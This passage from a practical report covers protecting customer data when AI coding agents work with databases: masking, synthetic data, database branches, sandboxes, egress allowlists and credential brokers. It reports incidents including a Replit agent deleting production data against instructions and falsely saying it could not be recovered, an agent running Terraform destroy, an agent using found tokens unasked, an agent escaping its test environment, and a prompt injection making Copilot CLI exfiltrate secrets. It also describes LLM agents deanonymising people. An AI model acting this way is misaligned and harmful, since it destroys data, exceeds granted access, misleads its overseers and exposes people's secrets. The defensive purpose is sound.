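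The census example breaks this limit for every value of ε. The telltale country never appeared without the person's record, so the e^ε term is zero whatever the value of ε. With the record, the country had a 92% chance of appearing, which would require a δ of at least 0.92.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,026, and the same observer could become 99.995% sure. Actual leakage may be far below this worst case. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) generated synthetic health data at ε = 10 and attacked eight easily identifiable records, and the attack performed close to guessing. It used only one attack, based on the closest synthetic row, so a better attack might have revealed more. *CoRTeC* (2026) ran four attacks on its own differentially private data and found that the real training rows were slightly farther from the synthetic rows than unseen rows were. That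 is encouraging, but the measurement combines thousands of people and could easily miss one who is badly exposed.

A generator usually achieves differential privacy by adding random noise to the statistics it learns from. The shop's count of Faroese customers, which is really 1, might become 3 or -1. Programming mistakes can undo the protection. Stadler and colleagues tested two such generators at ε = 0.1, which in theory should have guaranteed a privacy gain above 0.89, but two of the five hospital outliers got less than 0.1. Both generators had taken the list of possible values and the numerical ranges from the real data without adding noise. In the shop's case, Anna's record would have put "Faroe Islands" on the list. When the researchers supplied this information separately, most of the outliers got the expected protection. A company can avoid the mistake for countries by using a standard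 list, but sensible ranges for its order values are harder to find outside its own data.

Noise also makes the data less useful. The same researchers trained models to predict a hospital patient's risk of dying, using 1,000 records. Accuracy was 72.2% with the real data, 68.0% with BayNet's synthetic data and 62.0% with a differentially private version at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, the private version reached 68.4%, against 74.2% for the real data, so noise seems to reduce accuracy less when the table is large.

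### Masking a table

A masked copy is made from the real rows, so it keeps their duplicates, gaps and order histories. This makes it attractive for coding agents. Xata's *Postgres for AI coding agents* offers them copies of production databases with sensitive values masked before use.

Masking starts with a list of every column in every table. Someone then decides which columns identify a person directly, like a name or an email address, and which do so only in combination, like a birth date and a postcode. Dascalescu recommends a strict setting that requires a rule for every column. Without it, a column that a developer adds later could be copied unmasked.

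Each column then needs its own rule. The shop might replace names with invented ones, reduce birth dates to the year and delete login tokens. The rules also need to account for combinations of columns, which can single out most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together are unique for 87% of Americans.

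Next, the replacements have to match across tables. Anna's customer number also appears in the orders and refunds tables, and her email address appears in the support tickets. If the masking tool chose a new random number each time, her orders could no longer be linked to her customer record, and a query joining the tables would return nothing. The tool can instead calculate each replacement from the original value and a secret key, so that 48213 becomes 70356 everywhere. If the key weren't secret, anybody could run a list of known email addresses through the same calculation and look for matches. The agent must not be able to reach the key or any lookup table of replacements.

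Matching replacements keep Anna's history together, which is useful but also a privacy risk. Customer 70356 still has all of Anna's orders on their real dates. A friend who remembers two or three of her purchases could find her record and read everything else in it.

Finally, somebody should check the copy before an agent connects to it, for example by searching every table for a sample of real names and email addresses. The search often finds them in places nobody listed, such as an error log or an old backup table.

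Heavier masking protects more people but removes details that make the copy useful. Reducing Anna's birth date to 1996 makes her harder to identify, but it removes the 29 February that would have exposed the bug. Stadler and colleagues tested a thorough procedure based on one from NHS England, which groups categories, caps extreme numbers, deletes rows with rare values and requires at least ten people to share each combination of demographic details. It protected two of the five hospital outliers well, because it was likely to delete their rows. The other three remained exposed to at least one attack. Prediction accuracy fell only from 72.2% to 70.5%, a smaller drop than with any of the synthetic data. In the shop's data, the procedure would probably delete Anna's row, which is one of the most likely to break the software.

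### Free text and re-identification

Column rules do not work for delivery notes, complaints and support tickets, where customers can write anything. Masking tools search such text for names, places, dates and other identifiers and replace them with placeholders, but they miss some. The tool used in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) found just over 91% of identifiers. In its comparison, *SurrogateShield* (2026) lists street addresses, postcodes and API keys among the items that Presidio, Microsoft's widely used masking tool, did not support, so a masked support ticket could still contain a working API key.

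Text can identify a person without containing any identifier, so even a perfect detector would not solve the problem. Anna's note has no name in it, but its description may fit only one teacher. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that such clues may remain even when detection is complete, and *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) adds that placeholders leave a person's writing style unchanged.

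Finding that teacher used to take a person's time, but language models can now do it cheaply. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, usernames and links from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users at a cost of one to four dollars per person, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The summaries still contained employers and universities, which a careful company would mask, and people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. In a more realistic trial on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

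Wen and Li (2026) tested masking in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interview transcripts from public information about real people, so that they knew the right answers, and asked 15 model configurations to identify the speakers. The best five identified 47% to 48% of them. They then applied several defences to 143 transcripts whose speakers at least one configuration had identified.

| Defence | Average share of speakers identified |
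|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar items | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| False details in place of identifying ones | 34.2% |
| An instruction to the model not to identify anybody | 21.6% |

After Presidio masked these transcripts, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. The tool had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time. False details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcript errors.

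The instruction has the lowest figure in the table but would be the weakest defence after a leak, because anyone who steals the data can leave it out. When models obeyed the instruction and withheld a speaker's name, they had already found that name in 37% of cases. Switching off web search is not enough either, because three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of all the speakers from memory alone.

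These percentages do not predict what would happen to the shop's delivery notes, because Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online, and an interview contains much more than a note such as "leave it with the neighbour". A long complaint about a late wedding dress is closer to an interview. The simplest solution is to leave free-text columns out of the copy unless the task needs them, and in that case to fill them with invented notes of similar length that include some odd characters.

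Placeholders also fail when the recipient already knows who they refer to. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) tested agents on 200 privacy tasks and found that agents shown a placeholder instead of a name still disclose what that person did. If an agent tells Anna's colleague that "Person 1", the cello teacher, has missed three payments, the colleague still learns that Anna missed them.

### A small sample of real rows

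The fifth substitute is a small set of real records, perhaps 100 of the shop's 100,000. Somebody selects the rows, either at random or because they are related to a bug, and removes the columns the task does not need. Real rows are useful for reproducing one customer's problem, checking the format of an import file, or seeing whether masking has removed something important.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare problems. If one row in a thousand has an irregularity, 100 random rows have less than a 10% chance of including such a row. Picking the rows that caused the failure works much better, but those rows often belong to unusual people. Anna, for example, has a one in a thousand chance of being in the random sample but is certain to be in the sample for the leap-year bug.

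The sample reveals more about the people in it than any of the other four substitutes would, but it may be safer than a masked copy for the customers as a whole. A leak of the sample exposes 100 people, while a leak of a full masked copy would expose 1,000 if only 1% of the customers in it were identifiable from their orders or notes. A company can therefore reasonably prefer a few real rows, with names removed, to a masked version of everything, especially if it deletes those rows when the task is done.

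### How much work the substitutes can do

There seems to be no good comparison of one agent doing the same software task with real, masked and synthetic data. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software testing and from language models answering questions about masked text.

Masserini and colleagues took the input that triggered each of their 19 bugs, anonymised it in several ways, and checked whether the app still failed. They tested each setting 100 times, for more than 11,000 runs in all. When they replaced text with random characters, the failure reappeared in only 11% to 19% of runs. Keeping the original special characters, such as slashes and apostrophes, raised this to 49% and revealed almost nothing about the user. For numbers, the failure reappeared in 38% to 63% of runs, depending on the method. No method reproduced the leap-year bug, which was among the hardest, in more than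 8% of runs.

The loss in everyday work is probably smaller than these figures, because the researchers chose only bugs that depend on particular inputs. A full masked table also gives a bug many chances to appear, whereas each of their tests gave it one. In three apps, the random replacements uncovered new bugs. Still, the result for special characters is useful to anyone who writes masking rules, because it shows that a rule can often keep the feature of the data that breaks the software and remove the part that identifies the customer.

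Deußer and colleagues compared five language models on original and masked versions of eleven benchmarks. Most scores fell by a few points. The main exception was a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, where GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. Masking amounts of money also caused errors. When placeholders replaced two exchange rates, the model could not compare them and answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. An agent investigating refunds needs the real amounts, even if it does not need the names.

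The kind of masking also made a difference. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 when each person or place had its own consistent placeholder, and 0.52 when the same "redacted" marker replaced them all. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help. The study left out coding tasks and used models that are now about two years old, so the exact losses may not apply to current agents. Better models won't necessarily lose less, since the two most capable models in the study lost the most.

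A company can fill part of this gap with its own records. It can take the last twenty bugs that involved customer data, give an agent the old version of the code with a masked copy of the data, and count how many bugs the agent reproduces. If it reproduces seventeen, only the other three support giving it real rows, and a better masking rule or a few hand-written rows may be enough to cover those.

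## Database copies in isolated environments

An agent that needs realistic tables, masked or not, needs a copy of the database to work on. This protects the live database from the agent's mistakes, but a team needs other controls to protect the people whose records the copy contains. Those controls are easy to forget because a copy now takes only seconds to make.

### How a branch works

Copying a database traditionally means exporting every row and loading it into a new one, which is slow and doubles the storage. Many database services now offer branches instead. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data with it as possible.

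The usual technique is copy-on-write. A database keeps its rows in blocks of storage. When the online shop creates a branch, the service makes a new list of pointers to the existing blocks instead of copying the rows. If the agent changes Anna Joensen's postcode on the branch, the service writes a new version of the block that holds her row and points the branch to it. The live database still points to the old block and shares all the others with the branch. Deleting the branch doesn't change the live database.

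The time needed to create a branch therefore hardly depends on the database's size. Neon, a database hosting company, says that branching a 500 GB database takes about as long as branching a 1 GB one. Branches also add little to storage costs. According to *Branches*, Databricks' documentation for a similar service called Lakebase, changing 1 GB on a temporary branch of a 100 GB database adds about 1 GB to the billed storage.

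Database copies that take few resources to create suit the way agents work. Suppose one of the shop's last 1,000 transactions left the order counts wrong. Ang and colleagues describe how an agent could find it. The agent creates a branch from a state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the counts. If they are wrong, it discards the branch and replays the first 250 on a new one. About ten branches are enough to find the faulty transaction, and none of the replays runs on the live database.

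Current services perform poorly when an agent needs hundreds of branches. The researchers tried five kinds of agent work on six systems, with a two-hour limit for each, and no system completed all five. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, while reads in Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. But five of the six systems completed the search for a faulty transaction. A company that creates a few branches per task is unlikely to reach these limits.

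### Keeping the agent away from the live database

A branch protects the live database only if the agent cannot also reach the original. In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, although SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The app used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised.

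The agent also said that nobody could recover the data, but SaaStr did get it back. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, later said the right response would have been to challenge the agent's statement. A company should find out what it can restore from the hosting service, ideally by rehearsing a recovery before the agent starts work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible" and promised to separate the two kinds of database, according to SFist (2025). Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the change was soon in beta. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but cannot write to the production one. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's changes in table structure to production,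 but first it flags any that could remove data, offers a trial on a migrated copy and waits for approval. This would have prevented SaaStr's loss, although a user who approves deleting a column without reading the warning can still lose its data. The separation is also not universal, and Replit still tells owners of older apps how to check whether development and production share a database.

The accident at DataTalks.Club shows that shared infrastructure can be as dangerous as a shared database. Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. He was setting up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

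In March, Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent loaded the old state file, which described the production system. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything the file listed, including the database.

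The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. AWS support found and restored one that Grigorev had not known about and could not see in his own console. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He has since added backups outside Terraform's control, so that a single command cannot delete everything again. Contrary to what TechRepublic reported, he also restricted the agent, which may no longer run Terraform commands or write files.

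The PocketOS agent was also supposed to be working away from live data. TechRepublic reports that it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The separation did not protect the live data because the agent's token worked everywhere.

To close every route to production, a company can put the branch in a separate cloud account, as Grigorev is considering for his next project, and give the agent a password that works only on the branch. It can also block the live database's address with a network rule, in case the agent finds a production password in a forgotten file. The agent should not have access to the key that creates branches, because that key may also control the original database. Neon's October 2026 guide to building cloud agents avoids this risk by having a program outside the sandbox hold the key, create one branch for each task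 and pass only that branch's connection details to the agent.

### The rows on a branch are still real

The same guide's instructions to the agent describe its environment as a "safe clone of the production codebase and database". The clone protects the shop's operations but not Anna, because her name, birth date and delivery note are the same on the branch as in the original. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, call the first kind of protection state safety and the second data safety, and argue that branching provides only state safety.

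The default settings make full copies likely. According to Neon's *Branching*, a new branch contains all of its parent's data unless the user chooses to copy only the schema. It is safer to create one masked database and make every branch from it, because each branch then inherits the masking and developers don't have to remember to apply it.

Like a branch, a read-only connection can still expose sensitive data to an agent. Replit's agent cannot change the production database, but for most apps it can read a continuously updated copy of it. Replit suggests prompting the agent to show the five newest rows of the app's main table. The change that followed the SaaStr deletion protects live data well against loss, but it does not stop an agent from reading customer records.

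Branches can increase the risk of disclosure because they are easy to create. The ten branches in the search for a faulty transaction take up little extra storage, but each one gives access to all 100,000 customers' records. Access rules also diverge after a branch is created. In Lakebase, withdrawing a user's permissions on the parent has no effect on existing branches. If the shop finds that an agent has too much access and revokes the excess only on the live database, the agent can still read every branch on which it had that access.

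### The sandbox around the agent

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach while it works with the copy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude's code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has selected and Claude's settings folder.

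For customer data, a temporary container or virtual machine is better than a sandbox that can read the files on a developer's laptop. Laptops often hold other databases, exports and passwords, and the agent could reach all of them through such a sandbox. A container can start with only the project's code and a connection to the branch, and the company can delete the whole environment when the task ends.

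The alternative is to have a person approve each risky action. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests mounted up. After Anthropic introduced the sandbox, requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do most of its work inside the boundary without asking. With fewer requests to review, people may read each one more carefully.

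Isolation makes agents harder for security teams to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their monitoring software could not track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A company can partly compensate by having the database log each query and the network proxy log each connection. Both logs are kept outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them.

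Anthropic's experience also favours established tools. Its standard container and virtualisation software held up, while a proxy that its engineers had written themselves failed.

Isolation can also fail outright. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports in its November bulletin *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that a security researcher's AI agent escaped its testing environment and gained unauthorised access to an internal tool. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents reports that a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during tests meant to be offline. A company should therefore check from inside the sandbox that the network is closed before loading any data.

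### Where the sandbox can send data

An egress control limits where data can go from the sandbox, usually with an allowlist of permitted destinations. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex turns off the agent's internet access by default. Each task begins with setup scripts that have full internet access so they can install software, and the agent starts after they finish.

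This order also works for a database copy. The company installs the software, closes the network and only then connects the copy. This way, no installation script runs with access to both the customer table and an open network connection, and the agent seldom needs to download anything later.

Some tasks need the internet. Codex users can start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers use for downloads, or allow everything. They can also allow only the request types that normally fetch information, blocking those that upload or change it. OpenAI recommends allowing only the domains and request types that the task needs.

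The preset is convenient for ordinary programming but too broad for a sandbox with customer records, because it includes code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can open an account and store files. Blocking uploads helps a great deal, but the agent can still send a small amount of data in the address of a page it requests. The Copilot Cowork flaw that Willison described relied on such a request.

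Anthropic had a similar problem with a destination it ran itself. Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so the API was on the allowlist. But the API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account, and an outside report showed that a user's files could end up in somebody else's account this way. The proxy that enforced the allowlist checked only the destination address, so it allowed these uploads.

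Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is best understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the site can do. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token, which ties the permission to one account as well as one address. The shop would face the same issue if it permitted its database host's entire domain. The agent may then be able to connect to other customers' databases there, including an attacker's, so the rule should name the branch's exact address.

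Egress control is useful even when the agent reads nothing written by strangers. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a harmful step among ordinary ones. Claude sent the contents of a credentials file to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Filters had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic believes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have prevented the loss.

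Even with a perfect allowlist, data can leave the sandbox by two routes. The first is to the model provider. The harness often runs outside the sandbox, as it now does in Cowork, so the sandbox's network rules don't stop it from sending query results to the model. A company that gives an agent unmasked rows must therefore be willing to let the provider see them, or run the model on its own servers. Given the breaches that Moore reported, a provider's promise not to keep prompts is a weak reason to trust it with the data.

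Data can also leave the sandbox in the agent's finished work. In Neon's guide, a program publishes the agent's code to GitHub as soon as the agent stops, and a person reviews it there. By then, any customer record that the agent copied into a test file has already left the sandbox. The screenshots in Corvin's report became public in a similar way. The review, or at least an automatic search for personal data, should come before publication.

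### When the copy expires

A database copy remains a risk after the task is finished if nobody deletes it. When a user creates a branch in Neon's web console, it is set by default to be deleted after one day, with options for an hour or a week. But the example code in Neon's guide for cloud agents creates branches with no expiry date, and the guide mentions adding one only as a good next step. A team that used the code unchanged would accumulate a full database copy for every task.

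Pricing can encourage teams to delete branches they no longer need. Databricks charges for a temporary branch according to the data that has changed on it, but charges for a permanent branch as if it were an independent database. A forgotten permanent branch of a 100 GB database therefore adds a noticeable charge to the bill.

An old branch also preserves records that the company has deleted elsewhere. Suppose the shop creates a branch on Monday and Anna closes her account on Tuesday. The shop removes her row from the live database, but changes to a parent do not reach existing branches, so an agent can still read her delivery note in the branch on Friday. To remove the note, the shop has to delete the branch or refresh it from its parent.

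Deletion may not be immediate even then. Neon keeps a history of changes so that customers can undo accidents. The history lasts one day by default and up to 30 days on the Enterprise plan. Replit keeps a production database for seven days after its owner removes it. Similar safeguards helped PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recover, so a company should keep these delays for its live data. For branches of customer data, it can shorten the history or count the delay as part of the copy's lifetime. Neon applies the same history length to all branches in a project, which is another reason to keep copies for agents in a separate project.

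Rows also accumulate outside the branch. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind both Ang papers, points out that an agent's work spreads from the database into files, caches, running programs and temporary extracts. An agent studying refunds might save the whole orders table as a spreadsheet to avoid querying it twice, and that spreadsheet would remain after the branch was deleted.

Deleting the whole sandbox is simpler than searching it for leftover data. The company first takes out the one or two files it wants, such as a code change, then deletes the rest. It also needs to delete any saved versions of the environment. DAPLab, for example, has released tools that save an agent's session, including its files and memory, so that the agent can return to an earlier point. Those saved sessions would also contain the spreadsheet.

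Logs are harder to deal with because they are usually stored outside the sandbox. Neon's example returns the agent's raw output to whoever requested the task, along with the branch's connection details. If the agent printed ten customer rows while looking for a bug, those rows could remain in a log for years after the branch is deleted. The company needs logs to investigate a leak, so it can keep a long-term record of which queries the agent ran, when, and how many rows each returned, with any customer details in the query text masked. The full output, including the rows, can expire with the copy.

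### Controls for a masked copy and for a full copy

A masked copy still needs most of these controls, because some of the customers in it remain identifiable. The main difference is that network access can be less strict. A company can reasonably allow downloads from a few sites if the task needs them, because a leak would reveal much less than a leak of the full copy. A masked copy that still contains complaints or delivery notes should have the same controls as a full copy.

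If the agent gets a full copy, the company must close the sandbox's network, but that isn't enough. Before creating the branch, the company must also decide whether the model provider may see the rows and who will check the finished work. The copy should also be limited to the tables the task requires, even though a branch makes it just as easy to include everything. An agent investigating wrong order totals may need the real orders table, but it doesn't need support tickets or any table that stores passwords.

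| Control | In place before a masked copy | In place before a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to production | None: separate account, password for the branch only, live address blocked | The same |
| Contents | A masking rule for every column, no free text | Only the tables and columns the task needs, no working credentials |
| Sandbox | Container or virtual machine with only the project's files | The same, with its limits checked from inside |
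| Network | Short allowlist, no uploads | Only the exact address of the branch |
| Model provider | Ordinary business terms | An explicit decision that the provider may see these records, or a model on the company's own servers |
| Expiry | Within a week | At the end of the task, and within a day at most |
| Leftovers | Sandbox deleted with the branch | Also saved sessions and any logs that contain rows |
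| Finished work | Automatic search for personal data | The search, then a person reads it before it leaves |

A team does most of this work once and then reuses it for every task. The main ongoing work for a full copy is having a person read the results. If nobody has time for that, the agent should stay on the masked copy.

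## Credentials that agents can use but not read

A credential is much less contained than a copy of the data. A copy of the orders table made in March contains only the customers the shop had then, and an agent's changes to the copy don't affect the original. A password for the live database also gives access to the records of customers who sign up in June, and possibly to a column that a developer adds in July. A token for a hosting account may cover functions that the hosting company hasn't released yet.

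Revoking a credential may not end all the access it gave, because some credentials can be used to create others, which may keep working after the original is revoked.

### Scope, lifetime and environment binding

Scope is the set of operations a credential permits and the resources it permits them on. One key from the shop's payment company might let its holder list refunds, while another also lets them issue refunds. Lifetime is how long the service accepts the credential, which can be a few minutes or many years. Environment binding ties a credential to one version of a system, so a key for the staging environment fails in production.

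A weakness in one of these can undo the others. Someone who steals a key that can only list refunds but never expires can keep reading refund records for years. A key to the whole hosting account is dangerous even if it expires after 15 minutes, because the PocketOS deletion took only about nine seconds.

Agents often get a user's access by default. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) points out that a coding agent on a laptop has no account of its own and runs as the person who started it, so it can open every file and reach every server that this person can. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built by staff inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. These agents then have access meant for an employee's whole job, and the logs may list their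 actions under the employee's name. Giving each agent its own account solves both problems.

Credentials also tend to last longer than anybody intended. In *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and system access, and that unsecured triggers can expose companies to further risk. Suppose a manager at the shop builds an agent that summarises complaints whenever an email arrives, and then leaves the company. If nobody shuts the agent down, a stranger's email could still trigger it, and it would run with its old access.

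### How an agent leaks a key it can read

Developers often keep passwords in configuration files, next to harmless settings such as the name of a server. An agent that needs the server's name may read the whole file. Before the agent does anything with the passwords, the harness has already leaked them by sending them to the model provider in the prompt. They may also end up in a log.

The coding assistant mentioned earlier, which leaked live passwords during a code review, did so repeatedly. According to its own account, reported by Udinmwen, it read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The owner would need the session logs to confirm the count, but the repetition is plausible because a warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless a person or the harness adds it to the new prompt. Udinmwen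 describes agents as lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings.

A company can prevent this kind of leak without relying on the agent's memory. It can move the secrets out of the configuration file, so that reading the whole file doesn't expose them, or give the agent a tool that returns one named setting at a time.

An agent can also use a key that it comes across. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describes such a case on a Google forum in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The agent read a local file of secrets and printed the tokens for the user's Telegram bots. It then used them to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. It had also started preparing a production release, and the user had asked for none of this. This is one user's account, but every step requires only a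 readable file and an open network.

An attacker can make an agent leak secrets in less than a minute. Heaton describes a test in which researchers at the security firm Adversa AI had GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, read a web page. The page contained instructions scrambled to get past safety filters, along with the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded and followed them, and a file of production secrets reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. A user who leaves model selection on automatic doesn't see which model is handling the session. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

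Harnesses can store secrets too. When a user of Claude Code approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials from such saved commands in 1,994 public code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The users probably did not realise that they were publishing the passwords.

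GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found nearly 29 million of them in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code changes made with AI tools leaked secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Some of that difference may come from who uses the tools, but keys are still safest when agents cannot read them.

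### Secrets that are gone before the agent starts

Some tasks need a credential only during setup. For example, the shop's code might depend on a private package that requires a token to download. Once the package is installed, the task no longer needs the token.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex handles this case. The user stores the token in the cloud environment's settings. The setup scripts, which run with network access, can use the token to download the package. Codex then removes the token before it starts the agent, so the token is already gone if an injected instruction tells the agent to reveal it.

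This design fails if the setup scripts leave a copy of the token where the agent can read it. A script can write the token into a settings file so that the next download works automatically, and removing the stored secret may not delete that copy. The shop can check by starting a session and searching the container for the token's value before the agent begins real work.

Setup also exposes the token to software written by strangers while the network is open. If an attacker has altered one of the packages, its installation program can read the token and send it out. The threat is realistic, since a worm in npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, was among the warnings Heaton collected from a single week in October. A token for setup should therefore only allow downloads of the packages the project uses. Setup should not have access to a database password, even though Codex would later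 remove it.

The two-phase design does not work for an agent that needs the service during its task. An agent studying refunds, for example, has to request refund records from the payment company, and may need to request more after it sees the first results.

### Following a request through a credential broker

A credential broker lets the agent use a key without having it. The broker is a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's request, adds the key and sends the request on.

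Anthropic adopted this design for Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version ran the agent's code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to use an injected instruction to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could have started new sessions without the original restrictions and given them work. Anthropic moved the tokens to places that the agent's code cannot reach. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, it keeps them in a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, and a proxy acts as the broker.

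Suppose the shop's agent needs the list of March refunds from the payment company. With a similar broker, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent calls the refund tool and specifies the month. The call goes to the broker with a token that identifies the session, but without the payment key.
2. The broker checks that the session exists and is still running.
3. It compares the request with the rules for this session, which allow the agent to list refunds and nothing else.
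4. It fetches the payment key from the vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payment company.
5. The payment company checks the key and returns the list.
6. The broker records the call, makes sure that the response does not contain the key, and passes the list back.
7. The harness adds the list to the prompt, and the model continues.

Anthropic's account covers the session token, the vault and the call to the outside service. The shop is responsible for the rules in step 3 and the check in step 6. That check matters because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. The broker must also tie each key to one destination. If it added the payment key to every outgoing request, an attacker could collect the key by having the agent send a request to the attacker's server.

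OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same arrangement and warns against loading keys from a secrets manager into the agent's environment at the start of each task. The agent's code can read them there like any other value, so the secrets manager no longer protects them from the agent.

Even with a broker, a less powerful secret often stays in the sandbox. In OpenAI's design, it is an "environment key" that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service. The agent's code can read this key, so OpenAI restricts the key to making that connection. Starting sessions and managing the vault require a separate key, which the company keeps outside the sandbox, so a thief who stole the environment key could do neither.

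Some sandbox providers build the broker into the network. Vercel's firewall, for example, adds the credentials as a request leaves the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The agent can then use ordinary programs that weren't written to work with a broker. Most web traffic is encrypted, so this kind of firewall generally has to decrypt each request before adding credentials. The sandbox must therefore accept the firewall's certificate, and programs that accept only the original service's certificate will fail to connect.

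Anthropic handles Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, differently. During setup, Managed Agents uses a repository's token to download the code and then connects the token to the local copy, so that the agent can fetch and publish changes without handling the token. A company that builds its own version should be careful how it connects the token. The simplest way is to write it into the repository's web address, but Git stores that address in a plain text file inside the project, where an agent that can read the project could also read the token.

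### Tokens issued for one task

A company can also limit the credential so that a thief gains little from it. A program that runs outside the sandbox and starts the agent's tasks asks an issuing service for a new token, stating what the task needs, such as permission to list refunds in production for 15 minutes. The service checks that this kind of task may have such a token, then creates it. When the agent makes a request, the payment company checks the token's scope and expiry time. After 15 minutes, the token no longer works, even if a copy remains in a log or on GitHub.

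Nobody has to find and revoke credentials that expire when the job is complete, a step people often forget. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list such credentials among their prerequisites for any agent.

Short-lived tokens are awkward for long tasks. An agent that works for six hours needs 24 tokens of 15 minutes each. If the agent renews them itself, it needs another credential that lasts all six hours, and an attacker would steal that one instead. The program outside the sandbox should renew the tokens and should stop when the task ends.

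Revocation can also be slower than people expect. Some services look up each token in a central list, so a revoked token fails at once. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which is faster, but a stolen token may then work until it expires, even after it is revoked. The shop should find out which method its services use before it chooses how long tokens last.

Many services offer only permanent keys. A broker can keep such a key in the vault and accept an agent's requests only with a token for the current session. When the session ends, the agent loses access, although the key remains valid. This combination suits most of the shop's tasks because it doesn't require the payment company to change anything.

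### Misuse through the broker

A broker stops the agent from revealing the key, but the agent can still misuse the access the key gives. Suppose the payment key can issue refunds, and the broker forwards any request addressed to the payment company. A customer writes a message with a hidden instruction to refund 500 orders. The agent sends 500 requests, the broker adds the key to each, and the shop loses the money even though nobody has stolen the key.

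Anthropic says it did not rely on narrow scope when designing Managed Agents because limiting a token "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and such assumptions become less safe as models improve. A capable agent might combine several harmless-looking permissions in a way that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason not to rely only on a narrow token in the sandbox, but a poor reason to put a broad key behind a broker, because a more capable agent can also do more with the requests that the broker forwards. The broker protects the key from theft and narrow scope limits its misuse, so improving one does not reduce the need for the other.

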